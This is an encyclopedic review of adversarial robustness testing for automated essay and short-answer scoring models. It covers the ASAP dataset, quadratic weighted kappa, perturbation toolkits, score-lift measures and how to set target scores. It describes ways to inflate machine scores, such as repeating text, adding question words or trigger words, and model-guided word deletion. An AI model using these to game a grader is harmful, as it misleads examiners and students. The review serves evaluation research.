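# Adversarial robustness testing of neural essay and short-answer scoring models

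## Automated scorers and the data they are tested on

In automated essay scoring, a computer scores an essay, usually with a model trained on essays that people have scored. In short-answer grading, a computer judges whether an answer of a phrase or a few sentences has the required content. Adversarial robustness testing examines how far these scores can be trusted. Researchers damage a student's answer, for example by shuffling its sentences or inserting a false statement, and check whether the score changes as it should.

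Machine scoring goes back to the 1960s, when Project Essay Grade predicted human scores from word count, sentence length and punctuation, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *SkipFlow* (Tay, Phan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the testing company ETS had used its e-rater engine for TOEFL and GRE, two exams that universities use in admissions. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) reports that machines had scored about fifteen million test takers in three years. It also describes schools in Utah and Ohio that had adopted the technology, and a shift towards scoring most essays with no human check. National exams may also adopt machine scoring. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical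 NLP* (2026), a feasibility study, found that large language models could score Estonian school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, but recommended leaving the final decision to people.

### From scored essays to a scoring model

Developers usually build a scorer from several hundred to a couple of thousand answers to one essay question. Two people score each answer, and some rule combines their scores into one. A program converts each essay into numbers, computes a predicted score from them, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the human score. After enough rounds, the program can predict a single score for a new essay.

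Many neural scorers produce a raw output between 0 and 1, then convert it to the question's own scale and round it to the nearest valid score, as in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026). Rounding can hide changes in the raw output. On a scale from 0 to 3, the raw output can drift by almost a third of its range without changing the reported score, while on a scale from 0 to 60, a drift of a sixtieth is enough to change it.

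The training data do not include the reasons for the scores. A rater may have given an essay a 4 because its argument was good, but the program receives only the essay and the 4. It can reduce its error by using any property of the text that correlates with high scores, whether or not a teacher would care about that property.

### The ASAP essays

Most experiments on neural essay scorers use the essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored and Kaggle hosted from February to April 2012. The per-question counts add up to 12,978 essays (12,976 is also a common figure), all by American students in grades 7 to 10. The average lengths below come from Kabra and colleagues; many other papers repeat rounded figures of 150 to 650 words. The last column gives the agreement between the two human raters, as Ormerod, Malhotra and Jafari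 report it in *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021). The next part explains the measure of agreement.

| Question | Kind of essay | Essays | Average words | Score range | Agreement of two raters (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | 1,783 | 420 | 2–12 | 0.721 |
| 2 | Argument | 1,800 | 430 | 1–6 | 0.814 |
| 3 | Response to a text | 1,726 | 127 | 0–3 | 0.769 |
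| 4 | Response to a text | 1,772 | 109 | 0–3 | 0.851 |
| 5 | Response to a text | 1,805 | 147 | 0–4 | 0.753 |
| 6 | Response to a text | 1,800 | 180 | 0–4 | 0.776 |
| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 205 | 0–30 | 0.721 |
| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 710 | 0–60 | 0.624 |

The score ranges differ so much partly because the final scores are calculated differently. On question 1, the final score is the sum of two ratings from 1 to 6. On questions 7 and 8, it is a weighted sum of scores for separate qualities of the writing, as *Automated Essay Scoring Using Grammatical Variety and Errors with Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains. An average across the eight questions therefore mixes different tasks, and a one-point change means something quite different on question 3 than on question 8.

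The competition's own test set is no longer available, so researchers use a five-way split that Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng published in 2016. In each round, researchers train on 60% of the essays, tune on 20% and test on the remaining 20%. Most train a separate model for each question, so the test essays answer the same question as the training essays and come from the same pool of students.

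### Quadratic weighted kappa

The competition judged entries by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and the field has kept it. QWK measures agreement between two sets of scores beyond what chance would produce, and penalises each disagreement by its square:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays to which people gave score $i$ and the machine gave score $j$, and $N$ is the number of possible scores. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the human and machine scores were independent. Perfect agreement gives 1, a machine that gave every essay the same score would get 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

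In a small example, people score ten essays on a scale from 0 to 3, giving one 0, three 1s, four 2s and two 3s. The machine matches them on seven essays and misses by one point on the other three, giving a 2 instead of a 1, a 1 instead of a 2 and a 2 instead of a 3. The squared differences add up to 3, whereas pairing the same scores at random would give 14.6 on average. The factor $(N-1)^2$ cancels, so QWK is 1 − 3/14.6, or 0.79. If the machine instead matches on nine essays but gives a 3 to the essay that people scored 0, the squared differences add up to 9, the expected total becomes 15, and QWK drops to 0.40.

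Researchers usually compare a machine's QWK with that of two human raters, which averages about 0.75 over the eight ASAP questions. Ormerod and colleagues state the usual goal, which is for the machine to agree with the final score better than the raters agree with each other. This goal is easier to meet than it looks, because the final score often combines two ratings and is therefore steadier than either one. Meeting it doesn't show that the machine would outperform a human rater measured against the same score.

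### The scorers

A feature-based engine combines hand-designed measurements. The usual example is EASE, the Enhanced AI Scoring Engine, an open-source program that came third among 154 entrants in the ASAP competition. It uses regression to weight measurements such as essay length, parts of speech, short word sequences and overlap with the wording of the question. In the comparison by Tay and colleagues, EASE reaches an average QWK of 0.699 or 0.705, depending on the type of regression.

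Recurrent networks do not need a hand-designed list of features. They represent each word as a vector of numbers and update an internal state word by word. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds controls over what the state keeps. In *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (2016), Taghipour and Ng averaged the states over all word positions and computed the score from that average. Their best single network reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.746. When Tay and colleagues scored essays with a plain recurrent network, average QWK was 0.102 using only the last state and 0.645 using the average over all positions. However, the average does not directly record the order of ideas.

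SkipFlow, a model by Tay and colleagues, supplements the averaged LSTM state with features meant to capture how well the parts of an essay hang together. It takes the LSTM's state at regular intervals of 20, 50 or 100 words and computes a number between 0 and 1 for each neighbouring pair of states. These numbers and the averaged state are then fed into the final layers. Average QWK rises to 0.764. Tay and colleagues call the numbers "neural coherence features", but they may not measure coherence, because the model is trained only to predict human scores. Its vocabulary is limited to the 4,000 most frequent words.

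*A Memory-Augmented Neural Model for Automated Grading* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a memory network that scores essays by comparing them with examples. It stores one human-scored essay for each possible score, picked at random from the essays with that score. The network computes a new essay's similarity to each stored essay and converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the stored essays and repeats the comparison with the result. Finally, it assigns a probability to every possible score and outputs the most likely one. Its average QWK is 0.78. The stored essays work somewhat like the sample answers that come with a teacher's rubric, though one random sample per score is hardly a statement of the criteria.

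BERT is a transformer, a network in which the representation of each piece of text draws on all the other pieces. Google trained it on a large body of general text, and scorer developers add an output layer and train it further on essays. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, built a simple version that pools BERT's final vectors into one score. It reached 0.74, no better than an LSTM. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Use of BERT for Automated Essay Scoring*, attribute such weak early results to pre-training that works mostly at the level of sentences, the small number of scored essays and the choice of training error.

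Standard BERT also limits its input to 510 word pieces plus two markers, and a simple scorer cuts off the rest. Answers to question 8 average 710 words, so such a scorer never processes the end of a typical answer, and text that a tester adds there cannot affect the score. Wang and colleagues avoid the limit by splitting the essay into segments and combining the results. Another remedy for BERT's weak results was to bring back the older hand-designed features, and by 2021 the results that Ormerod and colleagues collected included a BERT scorer with such features at 0.801.

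An LLM grader is a general large language model that is given the question, the rubric and the essay, and told to produce a score. It needs little or no training on scored answers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) treats each model as one more rater, with fixed instructions and no examples. Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies up to August 2025 and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, most above 0.30. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, list GPT-4 on ASAP at 0.415 with a rubric and 0.474 with a few example essays. These values are far below those of trained scorers, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

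Developers can also train a language model on scored essays, and it then differs from other neural scorers only in size. Jin and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters this way and reached a QWK of 0.803 on ASAP. That is 0.002 above the BERT scorer with hand-designed features, although the two teams trained their models differently. Developers probably can't raise QWK on ASAP much further, given how often the human raters disagree.

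### What agreement leaves out

These figures are weak evidence of how a scorer treats an essay unlike those in the test set. One reason is that a single bad score barely changes QWK in a large test set. If the ten-essay example is scaled up to 1,800 essays, with misses in the same proportions, QWK is 0.795. Adding one page of nonsense that a person scores 0 and the machine scores 3, the worst mistake the scale allows, lowers QWK to 0.791, a drop too small to notice. The ASAP test essays don't cause even that drop, because they are ordinary school answers with no planted nonsense.

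The qualities of ordinary essays are correlated. Students who write long essays with a wide vocabulary often also stay on topic and order their ideas sensibly. A scorer that responds only to length and vocabulary can therefore agree well with human raters who were judging the argument. EASE reaches an agreement of about 0.70 using measurements of which few, if any, require the essay to make sense. Ordinary test essays rarely separate these qualities, so finding out what a scorer depends on requires altering the essays, for example by scrambling the order while keeping the vocabulary, or changing the subject while keeping the length.

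Kabra and colleagues object that QWK combines grammar, relevance, coherence and factual accuracy into one number and does not distinguish overstability (scores hardly change when an essay is heavily damaged) from oversensitivity (scores change a lot when it is slightly damaged). They add that very few publications from the preceding five years had reported anything beyond agreement. Evidence on LLM graders is more varied but hardly more conclusive. The overview in *Inside the Scorer* (2026) cites some studies in which their ratings hold up under formal statistical checks and others that find robustness failures and demographic bias.

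Concern that automated scorers can be fooled predates neural models. In a study published in 2001 and 2002, Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS invited people to write essays that would fool e-rater, and the writers were more successful at getting scores that were too high than too low. In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Researchers have since tested neural scorers on its output. Singla and colleagues cite both projects as forerunners of their own work, along with press reports from Utah of students scoring lower for relevant keywords and higher for unrelated content.

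## How a perturbation test works and what it measures

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an answer, made to see how it affects the score. A test scores an answer, changes it according to a rule, and scores it again. *Calling Out Bluff* (Singla, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020), another version of the toolkit paper by Kabra and colleagues, gives an example from ASAP question 5. A student had written about the mood of a memoir, and a memory network scored the answer 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. After the testers inserted two true sentences about aerobic and anaerobic exercise, the network scored it 3.

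The model scores both the original answer and the damaged one, so nobody has to mark the damaged one by hand, and testers can apply the same rule to thousands of answers. The test measures only the change in score. If the original score was already too generous, the test won't reveal it.

### Score lift

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, wanted developers to run such tests before a scorer goes into use. They proposed a general framework for estimating how much students could gain by gaming a scorer through changes to their answers that don't improve the content. They tried it on open-source short-answer engines from the ASAP competition.

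An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*, spells out a method of this kind. Its basic measure is the score lift, the average score after the change minus the average score before it:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Score}(R_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is an original answer, $s$ is the rule and $N$ is the number of answers. The patent describes a trial of three rules at several doses: repeat the whole answer once or twice, add 15 or 30 words from the question, and add between 5 and 30 academic-sounding words. Including the option of leaving a rule out, there were 54 combinations. For each of three engines and ten questions, the testers kept the combination with the highest lift. On four of the questions, the best combination raised one engine's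 average score by more than a full point. Repeating the answer two extra times raised that engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average, so testing each rule separately could have missed most of the increase.

The highest lift is a sensible figure for a developer worried about a well-prepared cheat. It slightly overstates what the cheat would gain, because the best of 54 combinations on one set of answers will usually do a little worse on new answers.

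### Four kinds of damage

The patent's rules imitate students trying to gain points. The fifteen tests in *Calling Out Bluff* are broader. Several of them, such as deleting the introduction, check whether the scorer responds to qualities that essay rubrics usually reward, and are not tricks a student would try.

| Operation | Tests |
|---|---|
| Add | Wikipedia sentences on the topic; Wikipedia sentences on another topic; sentences repeated from the answer; song lyrics; lines from public speeches; sentences from the reading passage; true facts; false statements |
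| Delete | The first sentences; the last sentences; random sentences |
| Modify | Broken grammar; badly chosen synonyms; shuffled sentences |
| Generate | A whole meaningless essay from the BABEL program |

The grammar test turns "Anita is going to the park for a walk" into "anita go 2 an park 4 the walk". The synonym test replaces one word in each sentence, so that a happy man becomes "a grinning man". The BABEL test has no original answer to compare with, so the testers look at the score itself, which should be zero.

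The testers set the size and position of each change to an answer. The toolkit defines size as the change in length divided by the original length, with values up to 25%. For position, the testers divide the answer into thirds and make the change at the start, in the middle or at the end. They ran the tests on 2,600 answers and five scorers: EASE, the averaged LSTM, SkipFlow, the memory network and a scorer built on BERT.

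Measuring the size of a perturbation by the change in length suits additions and deletions, but not other perturbations. Shuffling every sentence in an essay leaves its length unchanged, so by this formula the damage is zero. A claim that a scorer "tolerates 25% damage" therefore means little without the name of the test.

Additions make the answer longer, so a higher score may reflect the new sentences or just the extra words. The toolkit therefore runs additions in two ways, once with no limit on length and once with the final length held to that of the original. Holding the length fixed requires removing some of the student's text, so neither version completely isolates the effect of the added sentences. A difference between the two results suggests that length matters, and the testers found one for text added at the start or end.

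### Overstability and oversensitivity

The toolkit's tests damage an answer in ways that people are supposed to notice. For a test to be valid, *Calling Out Bluff* requires that a person can tell the damaged answer from the original and gives it a lower score. The scorer fails the test if it does not lower the score too. In adversarial tests of image recognition, by contrast, the attacker alters a few pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the program mistakes a bus for an ostrich.

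Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced the names the field now uses for these two failures. An oversensitive model reacts to a change that preserves the meaning, while an overstable model does not react to a change that alters it. In their example, an overstable model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent.

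In their 2021 study of essay scorers, Singla and colleagues define the distinction by size, comparing the change in score with the proportion of the essay that was changed. This is easier to measure because nobody has to judge meaning, but it is cruder. Inserting "not" into the central claim of a short answer, for example, changes one word but may rightly lose the student every point.

The two failures can occur in the same scorer. If it relies on a handful of words, an attacker can delete much of the rest without changing the score, or add a few influential words and change it greatly. Singla and colleagues found both failures, and reported that adding three words to an essay of about 350 could shift the predicted score by 50 percentage points.

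### Counting the changes

Suppose that a scorer marks five answers on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after someone shuffles their sentences.

| Answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 5 | +1 |

Two of the five scores rise and one falls, so the share raised is 40% and the share lowered is 20%. The score lift is 0.2 points. *Calling Out Bluff* instead subtracts the damaged score from the original, so it would list the same result as −0.2. The standard deviation of the changes is 0.75 points.

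The toolkit also reports the mean rise among the answers that rose, and here its definition causes trouble. With $f(r)$ for the score of the original and $f(r')$ for the score of the damaged answer, it is

$$\mu_{pos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f(r') > f(r)} \bigl(f(r') - f(r)\bigr)$$

where $N$ counts all the test answers. In the example, the two rises add up to 2 points, and dividing by all five answers gives 0.4. Dividing by the two answers that rose gives 1.0, which is what most readers would understand by a mean rise. The smaller figure is the larger one multiplied by the share raised, so it mixes up how many scores rose with how far they rose. The mean fall has the same ambiguity: 0.2 points or 1.0.

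The testers probably divided by the number of answers whose scores rose, despite the printed formula, because the toolkit's own results fit that reading better. For the tests that add text, the toolkit reports that the LSTM scorer raised the scores of 8.6% of the answers, with a mean rise of 6.1% of the score range. If that mean were taken over all the answers, those that rose would have gained about 70% of the score range on average, which is implausible for a few inserted sentences. Anyone comparing a new scorer with these figures should still calculate the mean both ways.

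The eight ASAP questions use different scales, so expressing score changes as a percentage of each question's range makes them easier to compare. Rounding can still hide small changes, so testers who have access to the unrounded output should compare that as well.

None of these numbers is enough alone. A scorer that raises the scores of half the damaged answers by a point and lowers the other half by a point has a lift of zero, the same as one that never changes a score. The memory network came close to that pattern, with about half of its scores going up and half going down. The shares of scores that rise and fall show the difference, but they count a one-point rise the same as a ten-point rise.

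### Edits that should not matter

By these measures, the LSTM scorer did best of the five, lowering the scores of about nine in ten damaged answers. But all fifteen tests are meant to produce low scores, so a scorer that deducted points for any change, even a harmless one, would also do very well. To rule this out, testers need a control edit, a change that should not affect the score.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer with both kinds of edit. Students describe how they would handle difficult situations at work or in a study group, and the scorer rates skills such as collaboration from 1 to 5. Language models from the GPT-5 family identify relevant features of each answer, and a regression turns these into a score. Walsh and Ivan chose 545 answers covering 30 questions and the whole range of scores. They had found in simulations that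 they needed at least 500 to measure the effects with the precision they wanted.

As a control, the testers had a language model rewrite each answer in simpler or more elaborate English while keeping its meaning. Reducing the average reading level from roughly grade 10 to grade 5 lowered the scores by only 0.09 standard deviations. The testers then paired each answer with a question about a different skill, and the average score dropped from 3.11 to 1.69, or 1.33 standard deviations. The two results are much more convincing together because they show that scores can stay nearly the same when only the wording changes and still fall when the answer doesn't match the question. Both authors work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only this system.

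Whether an edit counts as a control depends on what the exam is supposed to measure. Rewriting a response in simpler words is a control for a test of collaboration, where vocabulary is irrelevant, but it would damage a response to a writing exam that rewards a wide vocabulary.

Control edits can also go wrong. Jia and Liang avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that, among several random perturbations, synonym substitution hurt an LLM grader's performance most. If the synonyms were bad, as in the toolkit's example of the grinning man, the changed scores may have been correct rather than a sign of oversensitivity. Somebody has to read a sample of the edited answers before the result can count against the scorer.

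A stricter design damages one quality and tries to preserve the others. *Inside the Scorer* describes a version in which a language model receives the official description of weak work on one criterion and rewrites an essay to match it, with instructions to change nothing else. The model changes "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give" to weaken grammar, and to "Three tuors will be given" to weaken spelling. A scorer that marks the two separately should lower the grammar mark in the first case and the spelling mark in the second. The separation is never perfect, because bad enough grammar or spelling also makes the argument harder to follow.

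### Graders that change their minds

The neural scorers above normally give the same essay the same score each time, but LLM graders often don't. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Variation among a model's scores for the same essay accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 43 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 61 points.

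Across 500 essays, most of this noise cancels out of the average, leaving an uncertainty of less than 3 points in the score lift. Adding essays does not remove the noise's effect on the shares of scores raised and lowered, because many scores would go up or down even if the testers had changed nothing. Testers can account for this by scoring the unchanged answers twice and comparing the number of scores that move with the number that move after the damage. Averaging three runs per version would also cut the noise per essay from 61 points to about 35.

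Testers can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In Sunkavalli's data, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. Setting it to zero made one grader fully repeatable, while others still varied. Averaging repeated runs makes a score steadier but doesn't correct a consistent error, such as grading too harshly.

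A change of model version can distort the results more than random noise does. When Sunkavalli compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the newer version scored the same essays 133 points lower on average. A team that scored its original answers with one version and its damaged answers with the next would have mistaken this drop for a large effect of the damage. Scoring both sets in the same period mostly avoids the problem, and rescoring a fixed set of essays can detect it. Twenty essays were enough to reliably detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, required about 100.

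### What the attacker can see

The same scorer can appear robust or fragile depending on how much access the attacker has to it. Jia and Liang showed this with four programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They added misleading text to the paragraph and measured how much each program's answer overlapped with the correct one. The average overlap was 75.7% on the original paragraphs. Adding one plausible sentence, without any access to the program, reduced it to about 43%. Trying several such sentences and keeping the most harmful reduced it to 31.3%. A search that could query the program thousands of times and use its probabilities for each answer reduced it to 6.7%.

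Access to the model does not fully explain that last drop, because the search could also use ungrammatical strings of words, including words from the question. When Jia and Liang limited the search to common words, the average was 46.1%, no lower than when they added a single sentence without access to the model.

Most of the toolkit's tests correspond to the blind attack, because their rules are fixed in advance and not adjusted to the scorer. They suit the situation of a student in an exam, who sees the question and gets one attempt at an answer. They can't show how badly a scorer could fail under an attack tailored to it. When Singla and colleagues used the memory network's internal calculations to find the words that mattered least, they could delete 40% of an essay's words and change the score by less than 1%. In an earlier study, deleting a similar number of words without this guidance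 lowered scores by 20%. No student could run that analysis during an exam, but a coaching company with a copy of the scorer could run a similar one in advance and teach its customers which words to use.

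## What score a perturbed answer should get

A perturbation test needs a claim about what score the perturbed answer deserves. Without one, a tester may know that a score fell by a tenth but not whether it fell far enough. Researchers decide the right score in four ways: they expect no change, expect a drop of unstated size, set the score at zero, or use human raters to measure the drop. A scoring model can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

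### No change, or a change in one direction

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for testing language-processing programs. In its invariance tests, the tester makes a control edit, which should leave the output unchanged. For example, a program that rates tweets as positive or negative should not change its rating when "Cuba" becomes "Canada". In its directional expectation tests, the tester knows which way the output should move. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the rating more positive. One commercial program failed 20.8% of the tests that changed locations and 34.6% of those that added negative phrases.

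Both kinds of test come from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks how two outputs relate instead of comparing each with a known correct answer.

CheckList's directional rule is too lenient for essay scoring. Ribeiro and colleagues add an insult to a text and count a failure only if the rating becomes more positive by over 0.1, so a program that doesn't react passes. An essay scorer that never changed its score would pass every invariance test and every directional test of this kind. The toolkit described in the previous section avoids this by requiring the score to fall.

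It also helps to distinguish a score that doesn't change from one that moves in the wrong direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote pairs of replies, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and another model judged each reply on its own. Over 493 pairs, the verdict changed as intended in 37.7% and stayed the same in 44.4%. In the other 17.8%, the judge accepted the reply written to fail and rejected the one written to pass. A single failure rate of 62% would have combined the unchanged verdicts with the reversed ones. Both models had only seven billion parameters, so these percentages are a poor guide to stronger graders.

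An expectation of no change needs its own statistical test, since a study may find no significant difference simply because it has few answers. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) used one test where scores were expected to fall and another, called two one-sided tests, where they were expected to stay the same. For the second, the tester names a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out a larger change in either direction. When the researchers weakened the soundness of scientific papers, the average overall rating from language model reviewers fell by 0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is a poor result if unsound papers are expected to lose marks, but it would be excellent for an edit that was supposed to be harmless.

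People can check whether an edit is harmless. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), readers compared six research abstracts with reworded versions, and 88.9% of their responses agreed that the core content was the same. Agreement on individual abstracts ranged from 81% to 100%. Although the edits were designed to preserve meaning, about one response in nine did not agree that they had. The readers judged content, so a rater who also marks style could agree with them and still change the score.

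### The survey of 200 people

To find out how people would mark damaged answers, Singla and colleagues surveyed 200 participants on eight of the toolkit's fifteen tests.

| Test | People who lowered the score | People who raised it | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| Broken grammar | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| Wikipedia sentences on the topic | 87.2% | 11.3% | 38.2% |
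| Repeated sentences | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| False statements | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
| True but irrelevant facts | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| Song lyrics | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Random sentences deleted | 87.2% | 11.3% | 38.2% |

In every test, most participants lowered the score, so the testers were right about the usual direction. The paper claims that people always score the damaged answer lower, but its own table shows that after shuffling, 14.5% of participants raised the score and another 16.9% left it unchanged. The rows for Wikipedia sentences and random deletion are also identical, which may be a copying error, since such different kinds of damage are unlikely to produce the same results.

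Adding true facts lowered an answer's score more than adding lies did. Participants who marked down the lies mostly chose relevance and organisation as their reasons, from a list based on the ASAP rubrics. They seem to have objected to a stray sentence in the middle of an essay, whether or not it was true. The 23.9% fall therefore doesn't measure how many marks a factual error should lose, and a scorer could match it without checking any facts.

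The survey probably made the drops in score larger by letting participants compare the original answer with the damaged version. One group saw the original and its score before scoring the damaged version, and the other group scored both. The table combines the two groups. An exam rater sees only one version and might take a shuffled essay for an ordinary, badly organised one.

For human marking, Singla and colleagues chose tests in which the scoring models had lowered more scores than they raised and the difference was statistically significant. They wanted to show that the models deduct too little even where they respond most clearly. This left seven tests without human marks, including the one that replaces words with badly chosen synonyms. For those seven, the claim that a damaged answer deserves a lower score rests on the testers' judgement.

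The drops in human and machine scores are hard to compare because their percentages have different bases. According to the note under the table, the human figures are percentages of the original score, while the toolkit reports changes in machine scores as percentages of the score range. An answer that drops from 15 to 12 on a scale from 0 to 30 loses 20% of its score but only 10% of the range.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. In the toolkit's three tests that modify sentences, the averaged LSTM's scores fell by a mean of 23% of the range. For an answer in the middle of a scale that starts at zero, that is 46% of its score, more than participants took off for shuffling or for broken grammar. Singla and colleagues conclude that scorers do not penalise damage enough, but on these figures the LSTM penalised it too much. However, the paper elsewhere puts the average human reduction at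 3 to 4 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which is at least a third of the range. If that is correct, the LSTM penalised damage too little. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people lower the scores of damaged answers, but weak evidence of how much.

### The check by two expert raters

Singla and colleagues (2021) asked two raters with more than five years' experience in language testing to compare damaged essays with the originals. For 50 samples from each kind of test, the raters said whether the score should change and in which direction, but did not assign a new score. The researchers chose these questions because they are easier to answer and their answers are more objective.

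For every overstability test except word replacement, both raters said that the score should fall. They often commented that they could not understand the altered essays. The study reports their agreement beyond chance as a kappa of 1.0. If both raters gave every sample the same answer, however, kappa is undefined because chance agreement would also be perfect, so the figure is best read as full agreement, uncorrected for chance.

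The right score was less clear after word replacement. The researchers swapped words for others with similar numerical representations, which may not be true synonyms, and the raters recommended a lower score in 78% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. They recommended a slightly lower score for essays with added trigger words, a few words chosen to shift the machine's score, because so little of the essay had changed.

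The experts agreed more about shuffling than the survey participants did, perhaps because some of the experts' samples had words as well as sentences out of order. Their answers are good support for calling a rise in score an error, but they can't show that a fall was too small, because nobody asked the experts how large it should be.

### Labels for retraining and marking

A researcher who only counts how many scores rise or fall doesn't need to decide how far each score should fall. But retraining a scorer on damaged answers requires a specific target score for each one, and research teams have chosen very different targets.

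For the toolkit, Singla and colleagues subtracted the average drop found in their survey from the original score. For broken grammar, for example, they deducted two points from every answer. Taken literally, that deduction would be two-thirds of the scale on ASAP question 3 and would put an answer that had scored 1 below zero. On question 7, which is scored from 0 to 30, it would be a very small penalty.

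The grammar label may also conflict with the exam's own rules. Singla and colleagues mention that some of the ASAP rubrics gave no weight to grammar, so a scorer that ignored grammatical damage in those essays was following the rubric. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces similar instructions for a persuasive essay that eighth-grade students drafted in 45 minutes. Raters should "read through" errors and score the work a student completed, even if the essay seems unfinished. Under such instructions, an essay that has lost its last sentences should lose credit for the missing content but not for stopping abruptly.

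Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, gave each shuffled essay the same essay score as the original and a separate coherence score of zero. They feared that essay scores of zero would teach the model to predict zero too often, and they wanted the network to rely on its coherence part to detect shuffling. When they used zero for the essay score, QWK on ordinary ASAP essays dropped from 0.724 to 0.449.

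The essay label was used for training and did not imply that shuffled essays deserve full marks. In the evaluation, the system gave a final score of zero to any text it flagged as adversarial. That is a severe penalty, because Farag and colleagues had shuffled only high-scoring essays, such as those with at least 10 out of 12 on question 1. The survey participants, by contrast, deducted about a quarter of the marks.

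The toolkit's target of zero for the meaningless BABEL essays is easier to defend, but it doesn't fit every scale. The minimum score is 2 on ASAP question 1 and 1 on question 2, so a scorer that gave these essays the minimum would still miss the target. The lowest score on each scale would be a better target.

A lowest-score rule is also much stricter than a directional one. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell sharply, as expected, but only 35% of the answers got the minimum. Under a lowest-score rule, the scorer was wrong about the other 65%.

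In short-answer grading, the label is often either "correct" or "incorrect", and the examiner's rules decide which applies. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a grader for medical exams with simulated answers from students who don't know the material. Some answers consisted of words picked from the case description, some summarised the case, and some listed a correct answer together with a plausible wrong one. The exam's guidelines count such mixed answers as incorrect. A teacher who gives partial credit might disagree, and would then find fewer errors in the same machine grades.

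The researchers labelled all 15,814 simulated answers incorrect, although three exactly matched real answers that human scorers had accepted. Three wrong labels make no practical difference, but there could be more, because checking for exact matches would miss any simulated answer that was correct but worded slightly differently.

### One shuffled essay under different labels

Suppose a scorer gives an essay 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, then gives it 7 after a tester shuffles the sentences, a fall of 10% of the scale.

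| Rule for the right score | Right score | Result for a score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | Fail, one point too low |
| A fall of any size | Below 8 | Pass |
| The survey's mean fall (24.2% of the original) | 6.1 | Fail, 0.9 points too high |
| Original essay score, coherence set to zero | 8, with 0 for coherence | Essay score one point too low; coherence needs its own score |
| Zero | 0 | Fail, seven points too high |

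The 7 is too low under some of these rules and too high under others. With a tolerance of one point either way, it passes under both the no-change rule and the survey rule.

The result also depends on how good the essay was. If the original score is 3 and shuffling reduces it to 2, the survey rule gives a target of 2.3, so the same one-point fall is slightly too large. A one-point fall matches the target when the original score is about 4.1. An average fall of 10% across a set of essays could therefore be too lenient for the strong ones and too harsh for the weak ones.

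Published averages may include rises as well as falls. In the 2021 study by Singla and colleagues, shuffling changed SkipFlow's scores by 10%, but almost half of the scores that changed went up. Under every rule in the table, a rise is wrong unless it is within the tolerance.

### Edits that do no harm

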